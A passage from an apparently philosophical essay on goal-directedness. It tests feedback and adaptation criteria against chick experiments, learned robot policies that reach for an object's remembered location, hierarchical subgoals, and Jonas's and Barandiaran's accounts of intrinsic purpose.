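The adaptation criterion solves some problems that the feedback criterion leaves open. The mouse makes one choice per trial and cannot correct it, so each trial is open-loop, like a snake's strike. Its behaviour can still be goal-directed because it would choose differently if the ice changed. The adaptation criterion also excludes the marble without the conditions that Nagel needed. If someone turns the bowl upside down, the marble rolls off, however often the experimenter repeats the trial.

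The method also helps with a torpedo that steers towards the louder side. If ships fell silent and only decoys made any sound, the torpedo would go on chasing noise, but its designers would replace the microphones with something that detects ships. For the torpedo and its designers together, noise is therefore a means, and the ship is closer to being the goal. Including the designer is less useful for Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon that heads for innocent victims against its designer's wishes, because it identifies the designer's goal when the victims need to know where the weapon is heading.

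The main objection is that, under the criterion, systems that perform well but cannot cope with a reversal do not count as having goals. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested 40 hungry young chicks in a position much like the thermostat's. He placed them one at a time in a straight alley with a food cup that moved whenever the chick did. For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. A chick that walked 10 cm towards the food ended up 10 cm farther from it, and could reach it only by walking away. For the other half, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so approaching it still worked but took longer.

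Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days. In some groups only the cup moved, and in others everything the chick could see moved with it. Chicks with the reversed cup succeeded in 35 per cent of trials when the cup moved alone and 22 per cent when all their surroundings moved, compared with 99 and 94 per cent for the control groups. The chicks with the reversed cup usually chased it away. When Hershberger finally kept the cup still, every group reached it in at least 96 per cent of trials.

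At least a few chicks in the reversed groups did learn, although the averages hide this. A chick started farther from the cup only after four successes in a row, and both reversed groups had an average starting position beyond the nearest one. The other chicks were probably still trying to reach the food. Hershberger interprets the approach as the automatic pursuit of an intended perception, the sight of the food close by. His results fit a system that has a goal and a fixed way of pursuing it.

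Kenton and colleagues could reply that evolution would have produced different chicks in a world where food retreated from anything that approached it. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This is plausible for the thermostat, since it explains why the device switches the boiler on in the cold and not in the heat. But it has the awkward consequence that a thermostat that came together by accident would have no goal, even if it were identical to one from a factory, because it would have no creation process to adapt on its behalf. Nagel, who considers only present organisation, would treat the two devices alike.

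*Agency from a causal perspective*, a later essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, makes the criterion less strict by treating adaptation as a matter of degree. One can measure how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change. Adaptation also happens on different timescales. For example, a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur. By these measures, the robot with the locked knee adapts within seconds and a few of the chicks within days, while thermostats adapt only when manufacturers redesign them. An engineer who wants to know whether a robot arm will still find the can after someone moves it needs a different test, because an arm that never adapts to a miswired gripper may still correct for a moved can every time.

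## Do learned robot policies correct errors or replay motions?

If a can moves, a learned policy can't correct for it until it receives a new camera image. Many policies use *action chunking*, in which the policy outputs a sequence of actions and the robot runs some or all of them before the policy gets its next observation. *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* (2026) describes this as trading some reactivity for fewer calls to a large network. Google's RT-2 used a new image for every action, but its largest version could output only one to three commands a second, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

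### How long a chunk runs without a new image

If a robot runs $K$ actions from each chunk at a rate of $f$ actions per second, the time it spends on one chunk is

$$t = \frac{K}{f}$$

A chunk of 50 actions at 50 Hz lasts one second. If someone moves the can a tenth of a second after the camera takes its picture, the arm keeps moving towards the old position for another 0.9 seconds. During that time its movement is scripted with respect to the can, although the motors still correct its joint angles. If the robot runs only the first 10 actions of each chunk, each scripted stretch lasts 0.2 seconds instead of one second, but the network has to run five times as often. In both cases, the time the network takes to compute a chunk adds to the delay.

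Policies differ widely in how many predicted actions they run. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), π0.5, a widely used policy from Physical Intelligence, predicts 10 actions and runs 5. SmolVLA, a more compact policy, runs 50 by default. At 20 actions per second, these scripted stretches last 0.25 and 2.5 seconds.

Replanning early helps only if the network finishes computing the next chunk before the arm runs out of actions. *LIBERO-Dynamic* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation with moving objects. Its version of π0.5 took 147 milliseconds to compute a chunk, about the time of three actions, while the arm ran the previous one. It succeeded in 48.4 per cent of trials when the arm ran 6 actions per chunk and in 39.3 per cent when it ran 16. An object at the highest speed tested, 9 centimetres per second, travels 2.7 cm during 6 actions and 7.2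 cm during 16. With only 4 actions per chunk, the arm repeatedly ran out of actions before the next chunk was ready, and success dropped to 23.9 per cent. *DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) handles the delay by computing continuously and discarding the actions at the start of each chunk that are already out of date.

Chunking can explain why an arm responds slowly to a change in the middle of a movement, but not why it misses an object that someone moved before the trial began, because the first image already shows the new position. Moving the object before the trial therefore gives better evidence of whether a policy replays motions.

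### Reaching for where the object used to be

Most of these tests modify LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. The standard LIBERO test repeats the training tasks with only slight changes in the objects' positions, so a policy can score well by reproducing a motion from its demonstrations. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved, replaced or removed the objects. Policies that had scored above 90 per cent failed almost completely when the objects were moved, although π0.5 still scored 38 per cent on one set of tasks. In one task, the robot was told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the experimenters removed the bottle, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup.

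Later tests identified which changes matter. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven conditions, including the camera angle, the lighting and the arm's starting pose. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) compared objects that look like the target with objects that stand where the target used to be. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after each change for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, another widely tested policy.

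| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra object of the target's colour | 97.0 → 92.8 | 97.2 → 93.0 | *LIBERO-VPro* |
| Another object in the target's usual place | 97.0 → 4.3 | 97.2 → 22.3 | *LIBERO-VPro* |
| Obstacle on the arm's usual path | 97.0 → 31.8 | 97.2 → 36.0 | *LIBERO-VPro* |
| Container closed instead of open | 97.0 → 58.6 | 97.2 → 64.8 | *LIBERO-VPro* |
| Object in a different pose | 97.0 → 25.3 | 97.2 → 30.3 | *LIBERO-VPro* |
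| Objects in motion throughout | 97.1 → 27.3 | 96.9 → 57.8 | Ren and colleagues |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 97.1 → 37.2 | not tested | Fei and colleagues |

Adding a second object of the same colour makes little difference, but putting a different object in the usual place makes both policies fail most of the time. The effect also appears on a physical Franka arm. In two tasks, π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials under normal conditions. When the experimenters moved the target nearby and put something else in its place, π0.5 succeeded once in ten trials on one task and never on the other.

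π0.5 and π0 also did worse when objects were moved farther. Zhang and colleagues moved objects to new positions and left the original positions empty. With moves of less than 20 cm, π0.5 first closed its gripper on the right object in all 40 trials. Its success rate fell to 55 per cent for moves of 20 to 30 cm and 24 per cent for longer ones. Its predecessor, π0, did so in 42.5 per cent of trials with moves of less than 20 cm and in none with longer moves. OpenVLA-OFT did not exceed 5 per cent at any distance.

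A policy that moves in nearly the same way after its instruction is changed may be ignoring the words rather than replaying a motion. Zhou, Xu and colleagues replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx" and saw nearly the same motion. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on one set of tasks hardly changed. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without any instructions scores between 86 and 99.6 per cent on the three LIBERO sets where each scene has only one task, but 9.8 per cent on the fourth, where several tasks share a scene. In the first three sets, the image alone reveals the task, so a policy can ignore the words and still reach for the right object wherever it is on the table.

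Asking for a different object is a better test. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce in a scene from the alphabet soup task, success fell almost to zero, and the policies still tended to go for the soup. This shows that the instruction did not determine the target, but it doesn't show whether the arm was heading for the soup itself or for the soup's usual location.

### Seeing without reaching

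If an arm goes to an object's old place, its policy may be unable to locate the object in the image, or may locate it but not send the arm there. Zhang and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish these failures. They first swapped the positions of the target and another object in five tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six policies almost always closed it at the target's old place. π0.5 reached the moved target in 42 of 200 trials.

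They then left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third policy, TurboVLA, sent the arm to the same place as before. π0, a variant called π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 sent it to where the newly requested object had been during training. For these three policies, the instruction selected which remembered location the arm went to.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the networks' *attention*, a set of weights that determine how strongly one part of the input draws on another. In π0.5, attention from the words naming an object to the part of the image showing its new position was 6.4 times the average across the image. In π0 and π0-FAST, it was close to average. Strong attention does not prove that the information affects the arm, so Zhang and colleagues also blocked connections inside π0.5. The instruction can influence the actions by two routes.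 One passes through the image, where the object's name is combined with what the camera shows, and the other runs directly from the words to the actions.

| Connections in π0.5 | Moved target reached |
|---|---|
| Both routes intact | 29 of 200 |
| Image route blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 |

(The first figure is lower than 42 because this count excludes grasps at places the arm might have gone to from memory.) The network therefore located many of the moved objects, and this information influenced the arm, but the direct route usually pulled the arm back to the remembered place. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 trials even without the direct route.

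Strengthening the image route and removing the effect of the direct route raised success with moved objects from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent on a larger set of ten tasks, without further training. For a milk carton, correct first grasps rose from 0 to 46 out of 50, so the policy must already have been able to reach for and grasp the milk in its new position. Neither adjustment helped with barbecue sauce, whose name did not draw clearly on the right object, which points to a failure of perception. Blocking either route did not help π0, probably for the same reason.

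Given how these policies learn, it is unsurprising that they go to a remembered location. In the demonstrations, each object stood in nearly the same place every time, so finding it in the image and going to its usual place required the same actions. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to match those actions, so it cannot distinguish the two rules. Similarly, a thermostat and a timer can behave alike on a mild morning.

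### General-purpose models as controllers

A model that has not trained on demonstrations of a task has no remembered motion to replay. Until recently, such models controlled robots too poorly for this to matter. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, reports that language models directly controlling a simulated arm completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of LIBERO tasks. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with much better spatial reasoning. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 83.5 per cent of trials on 40 tasks from LIBERO-Plus. The two results are not directly comparable, partly because Astra had demonstrations in its prompt.

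In Astra's control loop, the model receives camera images and the arm's position, then commands a short movement. The arm runs up to ten control steps, after which the model gets new images and a measurement of how far the arm still is from the commanded position. This measurement, which is included in the prompt, is an error in the control theory sense.

Replaying the demonstrations in Astra's prompt exactly would often have failed, because they came from differently arranged versions of the same tasks. On five difficult tasks, adding demonstrations consisting of video frames, a written description and the recorded movements raised success from 64 to 86 per cent. In one case, a microwave door had blocked Astra's attempts to grasp a mug from above. With the demonstration, the model changed the arm's orientation and adapted the recorded movements to the scene. On another five tasks, adding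 written force readings to the images raised success from 14 to 50 per cent. When the force rose sharply as the arm pushed a bottle onto a shelf, Astra pulled back, corrected the bottle's position and approached again. Zhou, Hou and colleagues selected these individual cases as illustrations, but the success rates suggest that the feedback made a real difference.

Astra was much worse at tasks that combine precise rotation and movement, with an 11.1 per cent success rate when it had no demonstrations. On physical robots, also without demonstrations, it succeeded in 40 per cent of trials.

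Toloka, a company that supplies data for AI development, compared several ways of using Astra on its own two-armed robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes two tests with 20 fixed scenes each. In the easier test, the robot had to put a single object in a single container. In the harder one, it had to pick the named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers.

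| Method | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Classical program, written by Astra, that detects objects and plans a path | 60% | 30% |
| Astra choosing predefined movements from text descriptions | 25% | not reported |
| Jev, a classifier model, choosing predefined movements | 0% | not reported |
| Astra turning camera images into movements | not reported | 90% |

The scores of 90 and 30 per cent on the harder test correspond to 18 and 6 scenes, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the company ran the test itself, on one robot, and the test doesn't show that feedback caused the difference. The classical program mostly failed on cases nobody had prepared it for, such as oddly shaped clamps. Toropov also describes no trials in which someone moved an object after the robot had started.

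Such trials would probably go badly for Astra because it takes so long to compute each command. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra needed 250 calls for 30 seconds of simulated walking. The calls averaged 39.86 seconds each, about 2 hours 46 minutes in total, and the simulation was paused while the model computed. In a real room, if someone moves the can while Astra is computing its next command, the arm will still head for the old position, much as it would in the middle of a long chunk. One researcher Williams interviewed considered Astra too slow and not reactive enough to sudden changes. A faster policy can take over part of the work. The Galbot Team paired Astra with π0.5 and reached 48 per cent on selected tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark for general-purpose robot control.

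### Correction, persistence and plasticity

The feedback criterion rules out a script, which would run the same way even if the camera froze or lagged. In *LIBERO-VPro*, however, π0.5's success rate falls from 97.2 to 19.7 per cent when its wrist camera's images are out of date. All six policies tested there also do worse when the gripper is hidden in the images than when the target is hidden. These results show that the policies use current images, especially of the gripper. But a policy could use an image only to recognise which stage of a memorised motion it has reached.

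In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence by interfering with the commands to the arm. They replaced 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the commands with no movement. LIBERO's standard commands are small movements relative to the arm's current position, so a script that lost a fifth of them would stop well short. Across seven policies, success averaged 70 per cent of its normal level. Delaying every command by one to five steps reduced it to 48 per cent. A delay affects a feedback loop, which would be correcting an error that has since changed, but would hardly affect a script in a static scene, since the arm would make the same movements at most a quarter of a second later.

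The correction has limits. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), false readings of the arm's position made no difference to OpenVLA-OFT, apparently because the policy could locate the arm in the camera images. But when the same kind of noise, at 2 cm, affected the arm's motor controller and caused real errors in its movement, success dropped from 96 to 47 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that noise in the gripper's reported position considerably harmed all seven of their policies, so reliance on vision alone may not be typical.

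Dropped commands are also a mild test of persistence. An unusual starting pose is a harsher test, similar to a push before the first movement. In tests by Fei and colleagues in 2025, it reduced π0's success from 94.2 to 6.6 per cent, and the best of the ten policies succeeded in only 50.3 per cent of trials. One of the ten, RIPT-VLA, had additional reinforcement learning in simulation but scored 36.7 per cent, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT. More practice in the usual scenes evidently did not teach it to recover from unusual poses. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) had reported 96.2 per cent under the same kind of change for a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will develop, so the earlier failures were not inherent in learning a policy from data.

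Reinforcement learning on physical robots is a more promising source of persistence, because the robot's own attempts include mistakes and their consequences. RECAP's lower failure rate on laundry folding and similar tasks is consistent with better recovery, but it is not a measure of how the robot responds to a shove. Training can also improve the pursuit of moving objects. In tests by Ren and colleagues, a mixture of static and moving demonstrations raised π0.5's score from 57.8 to 69.3 per cent, though the objects followed the same paths at the same speeds as in training. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) adds a separate checker that detects when a task is going wrong and prompts the policy to recover. This works in 75 to 77 per cent of cases, though the persistence then belongs to the policy and checker together.

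π0.5 shows some plasticity, since it can reach objects that are within about 20 cm of their usual places. It has much more trouble with new routes. An obstacle on the usual path leaves it with 36 per cent success, and a closed container, which the robot has to open before it can put anything inside, leaves it with about 65 per cent. Astra's retreat from the shelf and its new approach to the microwave are examples of finding another route, in scenes that stayed still while the model computed.

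Zhang and colleagues suggest that visual feedback in policies such as π0.5 may refine a movement without redirecting it. If so, the policy resembles a greylag goose rolling an egg to its nest, which corrects the egg's sideways slips with its bill but keeps pulling towards the nest regardless. A can-sorting arm that runs π0.5 would probably correct its grasp if the can stood 10 cm from its usual place, which would make its behaviour goal-directed by the feedback criterion. If someone moved the can 40 cm away and put a bottle in its usual place, the arm would most likely align its gripper with the bottle and pick it up.

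## Goals set from outside and goals set from within

In the tests of robot policies, a person told the arm which object to move, and researchers checked whether its movements followed that object. A householder similarly sets a thermostat's reference value by turning a dial to 20 °C. Many machines also work towards targets that no person gave them. A higher control loop can set a reference, as when a drone's planner passes a new trajectory to the flight controller. A learned component can generate a subgoal, such as opening a drawer to put a bowl inside. The most demanding case would be a system that chose a final goal, one it pursued for its own sake.

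Feedback can operate in all four cases, but it does not explain where the target came from. Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once a target is active, but not how one of several possible targets becomes active.

A target set from outside can be much richer than a dial setting. In NeuroAILab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction*, a person gives the robot policy PsiBorg a single image of the desired final scene. The policy compares this image with the current camera view, estimates how long it will take to reach the pictured scene, and uses that estimate to predict its next chunk of actions. The image specifies where everything should be, but it is still a reference that the user supplies.

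### Control loops that set references for other loops

Powers proposed that living things get their reference values from a hierarchy of control loops. The output of a higher loop sets the references of the loops below it, and only the lowest loops move muscles. When a car drifts towards the edge of its lane, for example, the error in its position changes the driver's intended steering angle, and the error in that angle changes how hard the driver's arms pull.

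The heated room can have two levels as well. Suppose the householder worries about mould and sets a humidity of 50 per cent instead of a temperature. An upper controller measures the relative humidity $h$ and sets the thermostat's reference value to

$$r = 20 + 0.2\,(h - 50)$$

The room starts at 20 °C and 60 per cent humidity, so the thermostat's reference rises to 22 °C. Warming the air lowers its relative humidity if the amount of moisture stays the same. The reference therefore falls as the room warms, and the room settles at about 21.2 °C, a temperature nobody chose, and 56 per cent humidity.

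An observer can find out that this temperature is only a means. If someone opens a window on a cold, damp day, the boiler works harder, so temperature passes Powers's test for a controlled variable. But if a dehumidifier brings the humidity down to 50 per cent, the thermostat lets the room cool to 20 °C.

A *self-set goal* is a goal or subgoal that a process inside the system produces while it runs, without a user supplying it. By this definition, 21.2 °C is a self-set goal of the two controllers together, so even a simple system can meet the definition. The householder still supplied the 50 per cent. In an organism, the hierarchy also has to end somewhere. Powers ended it with inherited references for the state of the body, which neither the organism nor a user chooses. When the body stays far from these references, the control loops themselves change by trial and error until the mismatch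 shrinks.

### How a learned component produces subgoals

In the humidity example, an engineer wrote the rule that sets the lower reference. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning* trains a policy to do this instead. Every $k$ steps, an upper policy issues a target $g$. A lower policy chooses an action at each step, and training rewards it for getting close to the target:

$$r^{\text{low}}_t = -\lVert s_{t+1} - g \rVert$$

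Here $s_{t+1}$ is the robot's position after the step, and the bars denote distance. The upper policy's reward is the sum of the task rewards $r_t$ over the same $k$ steps:

$$R^{\text{up}} = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+k-1}$$

Suppose the wheeled robot starts at (0, 0) and its charging dock is at (6, 0), measured in metres. A wall between them has one doorway, at (3, 4). The task reward is 1 for reaching the dock and 0 otherwise. The upper policy sets the doorway, 5 metres away, as the lower policy's target. If the robot drives half a metre towards the doorway, the lower policy's reward is −4.5. If it drives half a metre towards the dock, the reward is about −4.7, so training favours driving towards the doorway. With $k = 10$, the robot reaches the doorway just as the upper policy issues its next target, the dock. The designer rewarded only arrival at the dock, and the upper policy learned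 to use the doorway because that led to the reward.

An experimenter can test whether the target steers the robot by overwriting it. If the point (0, 5) replaces the doorway as the target, the lower policy should drive there instead, provided that its training covered such targets. A record of targets and movements is weaker evidence. Early in training, the lower policy often fails to approach its target. HIRO, an algorithm that Ofir Nachum and colleagues published in 2018, then replaces the target in the training record with one that better fits what the lower policy did. The new target matches the movement but cannot have caused it, because it was chosen afterwards.

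Language planners issue their subgoals in words. SayCan, a 2022 system from Google, has a list of skills that its robot can already perform. For each skill, it multiplies the probability that a language model assigns to that skill as the next step by an estimate of the robot's chance of succeeding at it. If someone reports a spilled drink, "use the vacuum cleaner" might get 0.5 from the language model but zero for success because there is no vacuum cleaner. "Find a sponge" might get 0.3 and 0.9, a product of 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. Later planners revise the remaining steps when a skill fails. Parada describes a similar arrangement in Google DeepMind's system, where a reasoning model passes steps to a vision-language-action model.

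In these systems, a person still supplies the overall task. Some learning agents also pick tasks to practise, and researchers call such agents *autotelic*. A common method measures learning progress, the change in an agent's success rate on a task. CURIOUS, an algorithm that Cédric Colas and colleagues published in 2019, picks task $i$ out of $n$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} + (1 - \varepsilon)\,\frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j}$$

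where $L_i$ is the absolute difference between the recent and the earlier success rate, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of choices made at random. For a robot with four possible tasks and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the choice might look like this:

| Task | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress | Chance of practising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a ball | 90% | 90% | 0 | 5% |
| Stack two blocks | 20% | 50% | 0.3 | 65% |
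| Stack five blocks | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |
| Open a drawer | 80% | 70% | 0.1 | 25% |

The robot mostly practises stacking two blocks, which it is learning fastest. It also returns to the drawer, because forgetting counts as a change. Once it can stack two blocks reliably, it mostly practises other tasks. The engineer chose the list of tasks and the formula but did not decide that the robot should stack blocks today.

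### Does a stated subgoal steer the robot?

When a robot prints "grasp the marker" and then grasps it, the sentence may have led to the movement, or the camera image may have produced both separately. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions the "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap".

In *ARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two existing robot policies to act on short written explanations, which they call reasoning traces. A trace describes the scene, the change that the next action should bring about, the action itself, what to avoid, and whether the task is complete. In an early trace for the instruction to put a marker in a pot, the marker is still on the table and the gripper should approach without tipping it over. Two commercial AI models wrote about 1.2 million traces for existing recordings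 of robot demonstrations. When the robot runs, a separate vision-language model writes new traces from the camera images, so the subgoal comes from outside the policy but from inside the robot system.

The table gives success rates in per cent before and after the ARC training. π0.5 is the policy that often reached for where an object used to be, and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy also predicts how the scene will change. The figures for the physical robot come from the *ARC* project website.

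| Test | π0.5 | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120, vague instructions | 15.2 → 45.1 | 20.6 → 44.9 |
| RoboLab-120, default instructions | 28.0 → 45.3 | 36.8 → 48.8 |
| RoboLab-120, specific instructions | 28.1 → 45.0 | 39.7 → 51.2 |
| MolmoSpaces | 17.8 → 45.0 | 39.0 → 57.6 |
| Reasoning tasks on a physical robot | 9.5 → 91.7 | not tested with ARC |

On RoboLab-120, both policies gain most when the instruction is vague. Many of the reasoning tasks also leave the target unnamed, as in "Everything made of wood goes in the bowl". One would expect this pattern if the trace identifies which object the policy should go for. But the policies also had extra training, and a large model interpreted the scene for them, so the gains alone do not show that the content of the traces steers the arm.

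Changing the trace is a more direct test. With only correct traces in its training data, π0.5 predicted nearly the same actions when Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave it a trace that conflicted with the demonstration. The policy could usually work out the next action from the image and instruction, so it had little need for the trace. They therefore replaced about 5 per cent of the training traces with ones that contradicted the demonstrated action, for example by forbidding the grasp. For these examples, training applied a penalty of

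$$\max(0,\; m - d)^2$$

where $d$ is the average difference between the predicted and the demonstrated action, and $m$ is 0.3 on the policy's internal scale. A difference of 0.1 brings a penalty of 0.04, and a difference of 0.3 or more brings none. The penalty teaches the policy to do something else when the text forbids a grasp, but not what to do instead. It has to learn that from the ordinary traces. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which has a larger language component, already changed its actions under conflicting traces and did not need the penalty.

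Two experiments on another policy, DeepThinkVLA, seem to give conflicting results about whether its written reasoning matters. The policy writes out its reasoning before every chunk of ten actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both. They used ten simulated tasks in a single scene, so the image alone could not show which task the robot should do.

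| Instruction | Reasoning | Success on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instructions and starting positions and differ only in the reasoning. Correct reasoning raised success on all ten tasks, which would not have happened if the text only accompanied the action. But success was still 38 points below the normal rate, where Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The instruction evidently had a strong effect of its own, although the conflict between the two texts may also have made the task harder.

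In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed the reasoning but kept the instruction the same in 100 simulated episodes. The success rate was 86 per cent with the original reasoning, 89 per cent with corrected reasoning, 91 per cent with reasoning that swapped grasping and releasing, and 90 per cent with gibberish. None of these differences was statistically significant.

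The two results conflict less than they appear to. When the instruction is correct, the policy can do much of the task without its reasoning. In earlier tests by Trinh and colleagues, wrong reasoning with a correct instruction lowered success by 19.3 points on the tasks in the shared scene but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets of tasks. With 100 episodes, Karnik and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than about 10 points, so they could easily have missed the smaller effects.

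Karnik and colleagues also compared the intentions to grasp or release stated in the policy's reasoning with the movement of the gripper's fingers. The fingers moved as stated in only 9.0 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent, and stayed within 2 millimetres in the rest. The cases with no movement are weak evidence, because an arm that is still approaching an object does not need to close its gripper during the next ten actions. The opposite movements are harder to explain if the stated intention controls the gripper. Changing the text altered the gripper commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks, but not reliably in the direction the new text described. In Trinh's experiment, the name of an object in the text acts as a subgoal, but a stated intention to open or close the gripper mostly does not.

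Karnik and colleagues used a separate model to steer the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, towards statements that were more likely to be correct, without retraining Alpamayo. On 300 difficult simulated clips, the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total slowing after such statements nearly tripled. The collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. With DeepThinkVLA, the same method raised the share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but task success stayed at about 78 per cent.

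How a policy learns to reason may affect whether it uses the result. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports that reasoning learned only by imitation did not help when the robot's actions had altered effects. Success dropped by 32.0 points, versus 31.6 for a policy without reasoning. The paper proposes rewarding the reasoning and actions together when the task succeeds. However, the version Karnik and colleagues tested had already been trained this way, so rewarding success does not guarantee that stated intentions control the gripper. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in an earlier Alpamayo model. After reinforcement learning, the model's planned paths often came closer to those of expert drivers even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

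Foutter and colleagues propose a strict standard. If someone overwrites "keep to the lane" with "turn right", the car's planned path must turn right, and the camera image must have no other route for restoring the original path. A thermostat's dial meets this standard, since turning it to 15 °C leaves no trace of the old setting. DeepThinkVLA does not, because its instruction still affects the arm after someone changes the reasoning. But a subgoal doesn't need to meet so strict a standard. Overwriting the subgoal in Trinh's experiment changed the outcome on every task, so the subgoal was one cause of the robot's behaviour, though not the only one.

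### A chosen subgoal can run as a script

A robot can act on a subgoal it has set itself without using feedback to reach it. Suppose a language planner processes an image of the table and selects "put the can in the bin", which determines which recorded motion the arm replays. If someone moves the can after the motion starts, the arm still goes to the recorded position. The behaviour has a self-set subgoal but fails the feedback criterion with respect to the can. A thermostat, by contrast, uses feedback to correct its errors but does not choose its target.

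ARC's robot falls between these cases. Each of its action chunks lasts one second, and in one physical trial the separate model refreshed the trace about once a second while the arm kept moving. If a new trace arrives late or fails a format check, the policy keeps using the old one. The policy gets a new camera image for each chunk, so it may correct its reach for an object even if the latest trace would no longer include picking it up.

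The choice of subgoal also needs feedback, because the system has to detect when a step is complete. In one case that Karnik and colleagues describe, DeepThinkVLA generated reasoning that the gripper was holding a coffee pot and moved on to placing it on the stove, although the gripper was empty. Puthumanaillam and colleagues warn of the same failure when the gripper hides an object from the camera. Feedback could then control the arm's position precisely while the plan advanced without a reliable check that the gripper held the pot.

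### Serving a purpose and having one

None of this would have impressed Hans Jonas. His argument against the cybernetic account of purpose, in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), runs roughly as follows:

1. A feedback machine links a sensor to a part that moves, so that what it senses guides its movement.
2. This link explains how the machine reaches an end state, but not why reaching it matters to the machine.
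3. Reaching food matters to an animal because its body survives only by constantly taking in and using new material.
4. A machine exists whether it is running or switched off, so nothing about its own existence depends on reaching the end state.
5. The machine therefore serves the purpose of the people who use it, whereas the animal has a purpose of its own.

The homing torpedo illustrates the contrast because it destroys itself when it succeeds. Subgoals do not weaken the argument, since a robot that works out for itself that it must open a drawer still gains nothing when the bowl is inside.

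Step 4 is the most doubtful. Laboratories can freeze bacteria for years without measurable activity and then revive them, so some living things can also stop and restart. Jonas could answer that a bacterium had to build and maintain itself before anyone could freeze it. His distinction would then depend on what produces and repairs the system rather than on whether it must run continuously.

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde turned this kind of view into a definition in *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent must be an individual that separates itself from its surroundings through its own activity. It must be an active source of its interaction with them. It must also regulate that interaction by a norm, a standard of better and worse, that comes from its own need to keep going. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, because the food fuels the processes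 that maintain its membrane and the motors it swims with. A thermostat switches on the boiler, but it fails the first and third conditions because a manufacturer made its casing and a householder set its target temperature.

A robot that drives to its dock when its battery is low comes closer to having a goal set from within, because it regulates something its own activity depends on. But the electricity does not make or repair its wheels, so the robot maintains its charge but not itself.

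Many human goals have nothing to do with staying alive, and some people risk their lives for them. Barandiaran and Rama therefore extend the account from the body to habits in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. A habit can maintain itself because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that make the next one easier. They compare a single habit to a parasite rather than a subject. Norms for behaviour arise only in a web of habits that depend on one another, where an action can help or harm the whole.

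They then set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The system must start an action in relation to a goal, and it must adjust the action to disturbances or switch to another strategy. It must also end the action appropriately, by registering success and moving on, persisting after a failure, or giving up for a reason. A robot with a good planner could plausibly do all of this. On their account, it would still lack the network of self-maintaining activity that makes one outcome better than another for the system. A policy whose parameters stop changing after training does not even have a self-maintaining habit, because using it does not strengthen it. A policy that keeps training on its own successful attempts is more like the river, although engineers run the training and decide when it stops.

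Barandiaran and Rama's main case study is a mistake that infants make. A baby finds a toy several times at place A, watches someone hide it at place B, and still reaches for A. They count the reach as goal-directed and treat the mistake as a breakdown in coordination among the baby's goals and habits. The robot policy π0.5 makes a similar mistake when it locates a moved object but reaches for the old place. But when the policy grips the wrong object, this counts as an error because it conflicts with the instruction, and the policy's continued existence does not depend on gripping the right one.

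### The functional reply

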